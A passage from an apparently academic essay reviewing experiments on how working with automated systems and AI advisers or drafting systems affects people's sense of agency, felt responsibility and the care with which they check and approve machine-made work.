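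Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, raised people's sense of agency without giving them any information or control. Participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle so that it would stop near a goal. The researchers told them that the circle would sometimes stop by itself, whatever they pressed, and it did so on 86 per cent of trials. On half of those trials, the circle briefly flashed white when the participant pressed the key. People felt more agency over stopping the circle when it flashed, although their key press had caused only the flash.

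A designer could therefore make an operator feel in control of a system that she does not control. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that such illusions raise ethical questions, but think these have to be weighed against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. They also expect people with a weak sense of agency to be less willing to accept an automated system's decisions, because users want to feel in charge. This is the opposite of what the fifth premise predicts for the official. But accepting a system in general is different from approving one of its decisions, and someone who dislikes the drafting system may still approve every draft.

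### The out-of-the-loop problem

Much of the interest in operators' sense of agency comes from what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. When an automated system fails, the people supervising it are often slow to notice the error, do not understand what state the system is in, and struggle to choose the right action. Ueda and colleagues cite the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France Flight 447 crash as signs that operators may be unable to take back control.

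The usual explanations for supervisors' poor performance are that their attention flags when little happens, that they trust a reliable machine too much, and that they lose track of the situation because they only watch it. Berberian and colleagues hypothesized in their review that a weaker sense of agency might be behind it, and said the next step was to test whether systems that give people a stronger sense of agency also improve performance. Ten years later, Pagliari and colleagues still called agency a "potential mediator", meaning a possible step between automation and poor performance.

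Evidence supports parts of this chain. Pagliari and colleagues cite research in which people paid closer attention to events under their own control, and in which their brains responded less to errors when their sense of agency was lower. They also cite a study in which drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed. In another study, a car's reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but drivers still failed to prevent a crash with an object in their way. These driving studies show that automation can slow people's reactions or leave them disengaged, but not that a weaker sense of agency is the reason.

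Causation could also run the other way. An operator who has stopped following the aircraft can no longer predict what it will do, and poor prediction weakens the sense of agency. Or automation might produce both effects separately, by giving the operator less to do and less information.

Nobody seems to have shown that a loss of agency causes the out-of-the-loop problem. In the flight simulation, the mouse experiment, the joystick experiments and Zanatto and colleagues' study of alerts, the researchers measured agency but did not test how well people coped when the system failed. The experiments by Le Goff and colleagues come closer, because the messages that raised acceptance also improved performance. But a message about the next manoeuvre is useful regardless of agency, because an operator who knows that the aircraft is about to turn left will notice if it turns right.

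A better test would change the sense of agency without changing what the operator knows or does. The flash used by Nakashima and Kumada would suit this. Researchers could show it to half the operators, let the automation fail without warning, and compare how quickly the two groups took over. If the operators who saw the flash took over no faster, their feeling of agency would be an unlikely cause of the problem.

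The joystick experiments give some reason to expect that result. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution to control may be enough to maintain people's sense of agency and so help prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. But in their recordings, joystick movements strayed further from the target as the computer corrected more of the error. At 90 per cent automation, participants felt as much in control as they did without help, even though they were following the target less closely. If the automation had switched off then, the cursor would have jumped to wherever the joystick was pointing.

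## Sharing a task with an AI

In most of the automation experiments, the machine did a fixed part of the work whatever the operator did. A partner, by contrast, may act or leave the matter to the other person. The official's office system would be such a partner if it sent out some of the drafts that nobody had dealt with. Whether she presses "approve" would then depend partly on what she thinks will happen if she doesn't.

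### A partner who might step in

Beyer and colleagues ran the basic experiment in 2017, and Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) describe it in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*. A ball rolled down a slope on a screen, and unless the participant pressed a button to stop it, it went over the edge and crashed. Participants sometimes played alone and sometimes with a supposedly human partner in the next room who could also stop the ball. A computer actually made the partner's moves. People reported less control over the result when they had a partner, even though immediate feedback showed them when they had caused it themselves.

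Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, found that people felt less agency the more points they lost, but that the partner lowered their ratings whatever the size of the loss. If people had simply been sharing the blame for the points they lost by stopping the ball, the partner should have lowered their ratings most when they lost a lot. Beyer and colleagues therefore think the effect arises before the outcome, while the person is still planning what to do. They propose that people can't help considering what the partner may do, which interferes with choosing their own action. Earlier research had shown that people feel less control over the results of actions they found harder to select.

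Brain recordings are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In a 2017 study, the feedback-related negativity, a brief voltage dip after people learn how an action turned out, was smaller when participants had a partner. In a 2018 study, having a partner was associated with more activity in the precuneus, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds.

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced the human partner with a small robot called Cozmo. Thirty people watched a balloon inflate on a screen and could tap a cube to stop it before it reached a pin. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it burst. In some blocks, Cozmo moved away from its own cube and went into sleep mode. In others, it woke up and could also stop the balloon, and the participant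 lost no points when it did. Cozmo was programmed to act on 60 per cent of those trials, when the balloon was nine-tenths of the way to the pin. After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 8.

When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they felt less control if the robot Cozmo could also have stopped it than if Cozmo was asleep. In a second experiment, Ciardo and colleagues replaced the robot with an air pump that had the same influence on the game, and ratings of control did not fall. In a third, a human partner and the robot lowered ratings by similar amounts. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that a machine has this effect when people treat it as an agent with intentions of its own.

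The lower ratings could also have been accurate. If Cozmo might have stopped the balloon anyway, the participant's tap made less difference than it would have without the robot. The best evidence against this explanation is the air pump, which affected the game as much as the robot did but had no significant effect on ratings. The robot and the pump were tested in separate experiments, though, and finding a significant effect in only one does not show that the two effects differ.

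If people's beliefs about the machine do matter, the way an office talks about it may matter too. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study by Petersen and Almor of how people assign responsibility when an AI system causes harm. Participants' answers depended on whether they read that "Dr. AI" had given advice or that someone had used the AI system to give it, especially if they had little experience of such systems. The study was about blame for other people's mishaps, but it makes it plausible that the official would feel differently about the same draft if her screen presented the system as a colleague with a name and a face.

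### Bobby

Beyer and Ciardo relied on ratings. Le and colleagues added a measure of binding in two online experiments with a virtual partner called "Bobby", shown as a smiling emoji. A circle grew on the screen, and participants had to press the space bar before it turned red. As in the balloon game, waiting saved points, but participants lost the most if they waited too long. Bobby was a program set to act on 30 per cent of shared trials, and only once the circle had passed 80 per cent of its full size.

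When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded immediately, and the circle turned green 600, 800 or 1,000 ms later. The participant then reproduced the gap between the tone and the colour change with the space bar, and rated from 1 to 100 how much control she had felt. Le and colleagues divided the reproduced interval by the real one, so a lower score means stronger binding. In a baseline condition, participants only watched the circle stop by itself. The second experiment used longer delays and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

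| Condition | Interval score, first experiment (123 people) | Control rating, first experiment | Interval score, second experiment (102 people) | Control rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.98 | 69 | 0.89 | 72 |
| Bobby watching | – | – | 0.87 | 70 |
| Bobby able to act | 0.91 | 63 | 0.84 | 62 |

When Bobby could act, ratings of control fell and binding grew stronger. For an 800 ms delay, the difference in the first experiment works out to about 56 ms. In the studies by Caspar and colleagues, orders from someone in the room had an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, lengthening people's estimates.

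The fall in ratings is well supported. In the second experiment, people felt clearly less control when Bobby could act than when it only watched, so a partner's presence alone does not explain the fall. But the ratings are a rough measure, because people in the first experiment rated their control at 32 out of 100 even when the circle stopped without them.

The evidence on binding is weaker. The difference between working alone and with Bobby was statistically significant in both experiments, but the Bayes factor was an inconclusive 2.31 in the first and reached 3 only when Le and colleagues combined the evidence from both. They also argue that binding increases only if the partner can act, but their second experiment doesn't establish this, because binding did not differ significantly between when Bobby acted and when it watched.

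Le and colleagues offer two explanations for the stronger binding. The first is that working with Bobby gives participants a choice. A participant who is alone has to press the key to avoid the worst loss, but one who is working with Bobby can leave it to Bobby, so pressing becomes something she chose. Barlas and Obhi had found stronger binding when people had more keys to choose from. The second explanation is that the brain marks its own actions more sharply when somebody else could have produced the same effect. Le and colleagues doubt that mental effort is responsible, because earlier work found that a heavier mental load weakens binding.

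The selection of trials may also have contributed. The scores include only trials on which the participant pressed the key, which in the first experiment was 82 per cent of trials alone and 68 per cent with Bobby. The figure was lower with Bobby partly because participants could not stop a circle that Bobby had already stopped. But participants may also have been more alert or acted sooner on the trials that remained. Le and colleagues found that how often people pressed did not predict their scores, but this does not show that the remaining trials were alike in the two conditions. Participants also saw a message saying who had acted before they reproduced the interval, so the implicit measure came after an explicit reminder.

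People who tend to attribute human qualities to machines did not react differently to Bobby on either measure. This does not support Ciardo and colleagues' view that treating the machine as an intentional agent is crucial, although Le and colleagues had introduced Bobby in a way meant to encourage all participants to treat it as one.

### Cadets with an AI adviser

Bobby could act but gave no advice, whereas the official's system recommends an action and leaves the last step to her. A series of experiments at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium is closer to her situation.

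In the first, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, had 31 cadets play drone operators. A grid showed the positions of allied troops and sometimes an enemy, and the cadet decided whether to attack. Leaving an enemy alone cost five allied lives. Attacking was free of risk unless allies were close by, in which case:

expected losses from attacking = number of allies nearby × probability of hitting them

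There were 10, 20 or 30 allies, and each ally's probability of being killed in an attack fell from 0.5 in the nearest ring of cells to 0.1 in the fifth. With 20 allies in the fourth ring, where the probability was 0.2, an attack would kill four on average, one fewer than would die if the participant held fire. With 30 allies in the second ring, where it was 0.4, an attack would kill twelve on average. Salatino and colleagues called these trials morally challenging and compared them with trials with no enemy or no risk to allies.

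The cadets worked with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the display only marked the danger area around the enemy. At the middle level, it added a scale showing the risk to allies. At the highest, the system also recommended "yes" or "no", whichever had the lower expected losses. After each decision, the cadets heard a tone and estimated the delay before it. At the end of each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

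Felt responsibility fell from 84 at the lowest level of help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, though the last two figures did not differ significantly. Binding did not change with the level of help. It was about 27 ms weaker on the morally challenging trials than on the easy ones, but Salatino and colleagues warn that a programming flaw may have distributed short and long delays unevenly across the kinds of trial. The flaw should not affect the comparison between levels of help, because each block had the same mix of delays.

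In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) then varied the adviser's behaviour. Cadets again played drone operators, with no AI, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally challenging situations, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. Binding was stronger in the morally challenging situations, the reverse of the earlier result.

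Treating this as a second case, after the Bobby experiments, in which an AI pushes the two measures apart is misleading, because responsibility fell when an AI was there, whereas the reported rise in binding came with moral difficulty. In both the 2023 and 2025 experiments, an AI adviser lowered felt responsibility, but there is no sign that it weakened binding.

A third experiment supports the result for ratings, but the effect was much smaller. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to carry out an attack that could harm civilians, allies or infrastructure. Felt responsibility averaged 75 without AI advice and 69 with it. Time pressure also lowered it, from 73 to 71. The researchers did not measure binding. The only significant effect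 they report on decisions came from the kind of situation. Participants attacked on 96 per cent of trials when an attack was clearly justified, 60 per cent when it was morally difficult and 2 per cent when it was clearly wrong.

People can feel less responsible when working with an AI without any detectable change in what they decide. The evidence on decisions is mixed. In the 2023 experiment, cadets made the choice with the lowest expected losses slightly more often with a recommendation (96 per cent) than with the risk scale (93 per cent), but not significantly more often than with the basic display (94 per cent). The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes experiments in which AI input made no detectable difference to battlefield decisions, and suggests that participants trusted their own perception too much to give the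 AI any weight. An official who had read the whole file might also disregard the AI, but one who had read only the draft would have little knowledge of her own to rely on.

### When the machine acts or gives the instruction

People can also show binding for actions that a machine performs. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, asked one group to judge when tones they had set off themselves began. A second group judged tones that a computer produced using a device that lowered a button with no finger on it. Binding appeared in both groups. Roselli and colleagues interpret the second result as a "vicarious" sense of agency, a feeling of authorship for another agent's actions, and conclude that seeing and hearing the key press is enough to produce it.

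The brain signals suggest that the two kinds of binding have partly different origins. Binding with people's own key presses seemed to involve motor prediction, reflected in the N1, while binding with the machine's seemed to involve the P2, a slightly later response that Roselli and colleagues associate with more cognitive processes. Calling the second kind a vicarious sense of agency is probably too strong, however. Buehner's participants also responded to a machine's key press much as they did to their own, and he took this as evidence that binding reflects causation.

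The result may not carry over to software. Roselli and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people showed vicarious agency when a robot physically pressed something, but not when it sent a digital command or when the partner was a computer without a body. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people did a shared reaction task with a human, a humanoid robot or a bare servomotor. Their sense of agency, measured by time estimates, dropped sharply with the servomotor, both for their own actions and for their partner's. Le and colleagues found the opposite with Bobby, so a machine partner does not reliably strengthen binding. The servomotor and Bobby differ in too many ways to say why, but participants met Bobby as a character and could leave the job to it.

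A machine that gives instructions is the closest parallel to the experiments on orders. In *When robots tell you what to do*, Barlas (2019) had participants press keys that they chose themselves, or that a human or a humanoid robot told them to press, and described the robot to them as either autonomous or not. Barlas measured both binding and participants' ratings of control. Participants lose their choice in both instructed conditions, which differ only in the source of the instruction. If losing the choice is what weakens binding, a robot's instruction should weaken it as much as a person's. The results of Caspar and colleagues (2018) favour this prediction, since random instructions weakened binding about as much as a person's orders did.

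*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in the military, cites a finding that people obeyed robot authority figures about as much as human ones. An AI that gave orders could therefore produce the same shift as a human giving them, but Bobby and the cadets' adviser gave no orders.

### Is it the same shift?

The table below compares the two situations on one scale. The cadets' ratings are halved because their scale ran from −100 to 100.

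| Experiment | Comparison | Fall in rating, out of 100 | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, first | Free choice and orders | 48 (responsibility) | Weaker under orders |
| Le and colleagues, first | Alone and with Bobby able to act | 5 (control) | Stronger with Bobby |
| Le and colleagues, second | Alone and with Bobby able to act | 10 (control) | Stronger with Bobby |
| Salatino and colleagues, 2023 | Basic display and recommendation | 13 (responsibility) | No difference |
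| Salatino and colleagues, 2025, time pressure | Without and with AI advice | 3 (responsibility) | Not measured |

Ratings fall in every row, but orders lower them several times as much as an AI does. The exact ratios mean little because the questions and tasks differ. Binding weakens only under orders. This may weaken the claim that AI produces the same shift as orders, but how much depends on why the two measures give different results.

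Le and colleagues think that ratings reflect a conscious attribution of responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly the brain links an action with its effect. If so, orders lower both the judgement and the feeling of agency, whereas an AI partner lowers only the judgement. The claim would then be false for the feeling but could still be partly true for the judgement, which is what matters for Milgram because he was describing how people see their role. Even so, a cadet who rates his responsibility at 59 on a scale from −100 to 100 still regards himself as responsible.

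The explanation based on choice accounts for more of the results. An order takes an option away, and binding weakens. Bobby adds the option of leaving the job to somebody else, and binding grows. A recommendation that the cadet may ignore neither adds nor removes an option, and binding stays the same. In the flight simulation, handing the decision to the machine lengthened time estimates, much as orders do. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on whether a system gives its user options or removes them, not on whether it is an AI. Choice does not explain the ratings, though, which fell even when people kept all their options. The ratings seem to depend on who else contributed to the result.

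The third possibility is that binding doesn't measure agency at all, which the machine-pressed button makes easier to believe. We then couldn't infer how people felt from its rise with Bobby, and would have only the ratings to compare. Those do fall in both situations, but people might rate themselves 5 or 10 points lower because they felt less like the author, because another agent really did contribute, or because sharing the responsibility was convenient.

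Brain recordings have not settled whether coercion and a co-actor reduce the sense of agency through the same mechanism, partly because researchers have mostly looked at different signals. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* points out that coercion affected the N1 to a tone, while a co-actor affected the feedback-related negativity, which comes later. Both signals are responses to the outcome of an action, and both were smaller when responsibility was reduced. This similarity is weak evidence for a single mechanism unless the same people show both effects in the same task.

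Caspar and colleagues suggested in 2018 that orders weaken the sense of agency whenever someone is in a position of low power, even briefly and without any institution behind the person giving the order. Bobby had no power over anyone, and the cadets could overrule their adviser without penalty. An official may be less free to overrule an AI. If her office asks her to justify every draft she sends back but none that she approves, the system's recommendation has some of her superiors' power behind it. These experiments did not test an AI of that kind.

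## Approving an action drafted by an AI

The cadets' adviser recommended an action and left them to carry it out. When the official approves a draft, the system has already chosen and prepared the action, and only her consent is missing. The fourth premise is that giving this consent is like following an order, operating an automated system, or both.

### What approval shares with orders and autopilots

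The table compares approving a draft with three situations that researchers have studied for longer. The autopilot in the table is the engage-only kind from the flight simulation.

| | Approving a draft | Obeying an order | Supervising an autopilot | Commanding a subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the action? | The AI system | The person who gives the order | The autopilot | The commander |
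| Who executes it? | The system, once the official consents | The person who receives the order | The autopilot, once the operator engages it | The subordinate |
| Are alternatives visible? | Only if the screen shows them | Usually, because not doing it is an obvious alternative | Partly, because the operator can see the other aircraft | Yes, the commander chooses among them |
| Does authority or a sanction stand behind it? | Not the system's own, but perhaps the office's | Yes | No | Yes, the commander's |
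| May the person decline? | Yes, at least on paper | No, though she may be able to disobey | Usually, by not engaging it | Yes, by not giving the command |

An official who types a dictated order still carries out the action herself. When she approves an AI's draft, the system has chosen the action, and it also sends the letter and stops the payments. In the flight simulation, time estimates lengthened with each of these steps that the machine took over. If only selecting and executing the action mattered, approval should weaken the sense of agency more than a dictated order does.

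The last two rows of the table suggest the opposite. An office asks people to approve drafts because some drafts will be wrong, so an official who sends one back is doing her job, whereas someone who refuses an order is defying it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) quotes a provision of the EU's AI Act under which the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. No army gives its soldiers a general right to do the same with their orders.

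Approving a draft also differs from fully supervising a machine. Baum and colleagues use the engineer Sheridan's list of what a supervisor does: plan the task, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result how to do better next time. A pilot who enters a route and watches the aircraft follow it does all of these. If the official finds a queue of drafts each morning produced by somebody else's settings, she can only monitor and intervene, and she has little to monitor because she sees the finished order but not the steps that led to it.

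Superiors have long signed letters that their juniors drafted, and this is probably the most familiar relative of the "approve" button, although commanding a subordinate otherwise seems least like approval because the commander chooses the action. The two cases differ in what the signer can find out. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager and a subordinate share training and unwritten knowledge of the organisation. The manager can also ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters, and correct him if he does not. The official could ask a junior colleague whether he had checked for a change of address, and he would probably check next time. She could type the same question to the system, but that might not change how it handles the next family.

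### One action to accept or reject

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to approving an action drafted by an AI. The analysis included 274 participants, recruited online, who oversaw a delivery drone that flew on its own. Each person watched ten 40-second videos. After 30 seconds the drone got into difficulty, for example because of strong wind or a low battery, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. When the video stopped, six actions appeared, such as landing or flying higher, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

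The system was designed to be accurate. In the first nine videos, the action that would save the drone was always available, so people with one option could rely on it. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience a failure. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about their own moral responsibility and that of the system and its developer.

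People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also thought they had done less to cause the crash and had understood the situation less well. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt, so a second option was enough to prevent the drop. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference between groups but could have missed a small one.

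This result matters for the official because everyone in the experiment could decline, yet those with only one option still felt less responsible. Ratings of responsibility stayed up only when people had a second way of dealing with the problem. An official who can only approve a draft or send it back has the same choices as the one-option group. However, rejecting everything could not save the drone, and Faas and colleagues call such an option a "pseudo-choice". If the official sends back the draft, the family's payments continue. Her refusal therefore achieves more than the participants' did, and she may feel more responsible than they did.

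People with one option also decided faster and saved more drones than the others, which is unsurprising because they had nothing to compare and the system had already removed every wrong answer. Restricting the choice to four or two actions did not improve accuracy. The one-option design thus improved performance but also lowered felt responsibility, and Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring human oversight makes sense in such a case.

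Few participants rejected all the actions:

| Selectable actions | Decisions to reject everything |
|---|---|
| One | 22 |
| Two | 11 |
| Four | 6 |
| Six | 11 |

These counts add up to 50, but the paper gives a total of 44, which is the sum without the four-option group. It also reports 2,800 decisions, although 274 people with ten videos each could have made only 2,740. With either set of figures, people rejected everything less than 2 per cent of the time. Since the system was accurate, every rejection in the first nine videos was a mistake, so the counts do not measure how often people would have caught a bad recommendation.

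Participants rated their responsibility only once, right after a crash that nobody could have prevented, so the experiment cannot show how responsible they felt during the nine flights that went well. Those who had several options probably thought they had picked the wrong one and felt responsible partly for that reason. People with a single option had no such reason for regret, and their lower ratings may have been an accurate judgement that they had contributed little.

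The responsibility that people with one option gave up did not clearly pass to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. Faas and colleagues say the same about ratings of the AI's responsibility, but they also report a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. When Caspar and colleagues had students give orders to each other, the commander took on almost exactly as much responsibility as the agent gave up. Milgram also described people handing responsibility to an authority. The people overseeing the drone seem instead to have felt that there was less responsibility in total.

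*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people with one option felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and that both effects grew over the ten videos. The session took about 40 minutes. The effects might be larger in someone who approves drafts for years, or she might get used to it. Among people with more than one option, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Feeling autonomous may have helped them, but seeing their drones land safely may also have made them feel more autonomous.

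The same paper describes a study by Strich and others in a real office. Loan officers had to enter applicants' information into an AI system and tell the applicants what it had decided. They had less say than the benefits official, because they had nothing to approve. Some regained partial control at the one step still left to them, by manipulating the information they entered so that the system would reach the decision they wanted.

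### Telling a computer what to do

If the official writes the instruction and the system carries it out, she is closer to a commander than to someone under orders. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on this arrangement. The experiments built on work by Pfister and others with pairs of people, in which a leader's key press caused an event that prompted a follower to press a key. The leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for that action's effect.

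In the first experiment, 35 people pressed a key that set off a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. Participants either pressed an arrow key, and the voice repeated their choice, or pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random. On each trial they estimated one of the three intervals between successive events. Estimates were short for the interval between the key press and the beep and long for the interval between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to the estimates.

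Didion and colleagues thought that the beep complicated the task and that nobody had a reason to care where the square went. In the second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, they removed the beep and replaced the square with a ghost that won or lost 10 points depending on its direction. Participants who could choose sent it towards the points on 99 per cent of trials. The results were:

| | Participant chose the direction | Computer chose the direction |
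|---|---|---|
| Key press to computer's voice | Binding | Binding |
| Computer's voice to ghost's movement | No binding | No binding |
| "I caused the movement" | Mostly high ratings | Mostly low ratings |

Averaged over both conditions, estimates of the interval before the voice were 42 ms shorter than its length would predict. Estimates of the interval before the movement were 31 ms longer than predicted, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants gave low ratings of causation whenever the computer chose, whether the ghost won or lost points.

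Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome of an instruction, but judge that they caused it if the instruction was specific and the outcome meaningful. Participants' ratings support the claim about specific instructions. They do not show that meaning matters, because the study collected ratings only in the experiment with points, which had no meaningless outcome for comparison.

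The conclusion about feeling is harder to defend. The interval before the final movement began with the computer's voice, and Kong and colleagues found that intervals that begin with an outside event tend to seem longer anyway. The statistics are also a problem, because Didion and colleagues analysed the error left over after subtracting what the length of each interval would predict. These leftover errors average roughly zero across all trials, so a score near zero means that people's estimates were typical for the experiment. It does not show that binding was absent. Didion and colleagues report that the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern, but a control condition in which the voice and the movement had nothing to do with the participant would have been more convincing.

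The ratings are more informative about approval. Participants helped cause the movement, since nothing would have moved if they had not pressed the space bar. They still gave themselves low ratings, presumably because they thought the question was about who had picked the direction. An official who presses "approve" also sets off an action that a computer picked, and she may say for the same reason that she did not really end the payments. But she can read the order before she sends it, whereas the participants learned the direction only after pressing the key. Her case falls between the two conditions, and the more carefully she reads, the closer it is to the first.

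### Signing text that a machine wrote

A drafted order is also a piece of writing, and researchers have studied whether people feel that AI-written text is theirs. They usually measure psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines as the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. This only partly overlaps with felt authorship. For example, a translator may control every word of a translation and still regard the book as someone else's.

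Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, studied people who used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write personal messages such as postcards. In two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the text the model had written, but they often did not credit the AI when they presented the text to others. Draxler and colleagues named this gap the AI ghostwriter effect. People felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but adapting the model to their style made no difference.

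In the second experiment, participants who believed that a human ghostwriter had written for them were more willing to say the text belonged to the ghostwriter than other participants were to say it belonged to the AI. This further suggests that people who give up authorship do not necessarily assign it to the machine. An official may therefore feel that an order drafted by an AI belongs to nobody, whereas she can easily think of a dictated order as her superior's.

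Later studies have mostly confirmed that people's sense of ownership depends on how much of the work they do. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews these studies and reports that the less people write, the less they feel that the final text is theirs. It also reports that suggestions of whole paragraphs may improve the writing but weaken ownership. In a two-week diary study of young professionals who used ChatGPT, ownership depended on how central they thought their own contribution was to the task. A short contribution can presumably be central, so ownership does not depend only on the number of words people write.

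*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. It also describes research in which people felt less ownership when the AI acted as writer rather than editor, and more when they worked its suggestions into the text by hand than when the program inserted them automatically. Clicking an "approve" button that sends the whole draft involves no prompt writing, editing, or inserting text by hand.

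This may apply less to the official because of the type of text she approves. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study by Wasi and others in which people felt less ownership of creative texts, such as poems, than of practical ones, such as emails. An order to end benefits is a practical text. The official may have composed her own orders from standard paragraphs for years without feeling that the prose was hers, in which case she has little sense of ownership to lose. She could still lose the sense that she made the decision, but a question about who owns the text does not measure that.

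Wasi and others also found that people would claim authorship of content they did not feel they owned. The official's name on an order is therefore poor evidence that she feels like its author, and it may also be poor evidence that she read it.

### How checking turns into approving

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is about how people come to accept work they have hardly examined. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who regularly used generative AI, then observed 36 programmers working with a coding agent, a program that writes and changes code by itself in response to a request.

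Interviewees checked the AI's work less when they were in a hurry, when little seemed to be at stake, and when the AI had done well before. One examined the system's work at first, then thought, "I can offload this." Some knew they were being careless and considered it reasonable for unimportant tasks. Others noticed only when something went visibly wrong, as when one discovered that an article the AI had cited did not exist. Several said they could stay busy with an AI for a long time, typing "yes" or "no" or asking it to fix something, without thinking about the content of its work.

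Dissanayake and colleagues then tested this with programming tasks. Each participant had the agent write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had an error that automatic checks caught, and one had a silent error that passed them. The researchers had told participants that a function could pass the checks and still be wrong. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

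Participants found and fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases. They did not simply wave the code through, since they did something beyond the compulsory check in 65 cases. But the extra checks often missed the point:

| Stage reached with the silent error | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
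| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants' errors were found in other ways, bringing the total to 28. In 34 of the 43 cases in which the error remained, participants rated their confidence that the function met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with Python helped (beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57 per cent), but experience with AI agents did not.

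A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after an error the checks had caught, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the second group had only six people and the tasks were not equally hard.

The official's draft order resembles the function with the silent error. It passes the obvious check, because the income form is missing and the rules require one. She would find the error only by comparing the date the office posted the form with the date the family moved. Rereading the draft or asking the system whether the order follows the rules would not reveal it. Like the programmers, she could check a fair amount and still approve the order with confidence.

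The experiment did not measure the sense of agency, and its bad approvals can be explained without it. Most programmers who left an error in place had not recognised it, so a strong feeling of authorship would have helped only if it had also made them look in the right place. Some participants, however, said they accepted code they did not fully understand because it passed the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that a person may keep formal responsibility for an agent's work without knowing enough to exercise it. This conclusion does not address how responsible that person feels.

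### The possibility of too much agency

The argument assumes that approving a draft weakens the sense of agency. Madary (2022) argues in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction* that computers often have the opposite effect, making people feel in control of actions they perform almost automatically.

Madary's argument starts from two cues that strengthen the sense of agency. One is the predictability of the result, which the comparator model explains. The other is fluency, the ease with which a person selects an action. He describes an experiment by Wenke and others in which participants pressed one of two buttons, as directed by an arrow, and a colour then appeared. Before the visible arrow, another arrow flashed too briefly for them to notice. When the two arrows pointed the same way, which made the choice easier, participants felt more control over the colour. Madary then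 quotes design guidelines in which Apple and Microsoft advise developers to make their apps predictable and effortless. He concludes that designers who follow this advice also supply the cues that make users feel in control.

These cues would produce an illusion only if people were not really in control. To argue that they may not be, Madary uses a theory by Norman and Shallice, in which things we see trigger routine movements by themselves and conscious attention holds back the ones we do not want. When attention is elsewhere, the routine runs unchecked. For example, one person who meant to take off his shoes took off his socks as well, and did not feel that anything had taken control of him. Madary suggests that much smartphone use is like this, citing a study in which people picked up their phones out of habit, often forgot what they had wanted, and were surprised at how frequently they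 did it.

An "approve" button is very easy to use and highly predictable, since it is always in the same place and the words "order sent" always follow. After a few hundred drafts, the official might press it automatically and still feel that she has decided each case. Her sense of agency would then be stronger than her part in the decision justifies. Baum and colleagues worry about something similar for whole organisations, where records of human review could make it look as if people are in control when nobody is.

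Madary makes a philosophical argument based on other people's experiments, and he did not test people approving actions. He also limits his argument to times when people use a device without a particular aim. He sees no reason to suspect an illusion when someone picks up a phone to check the weather and then puts it down. An official who opens a draft to decide whether it is right has an aim, though it is less certain that she still has one by the two hundredth draft.

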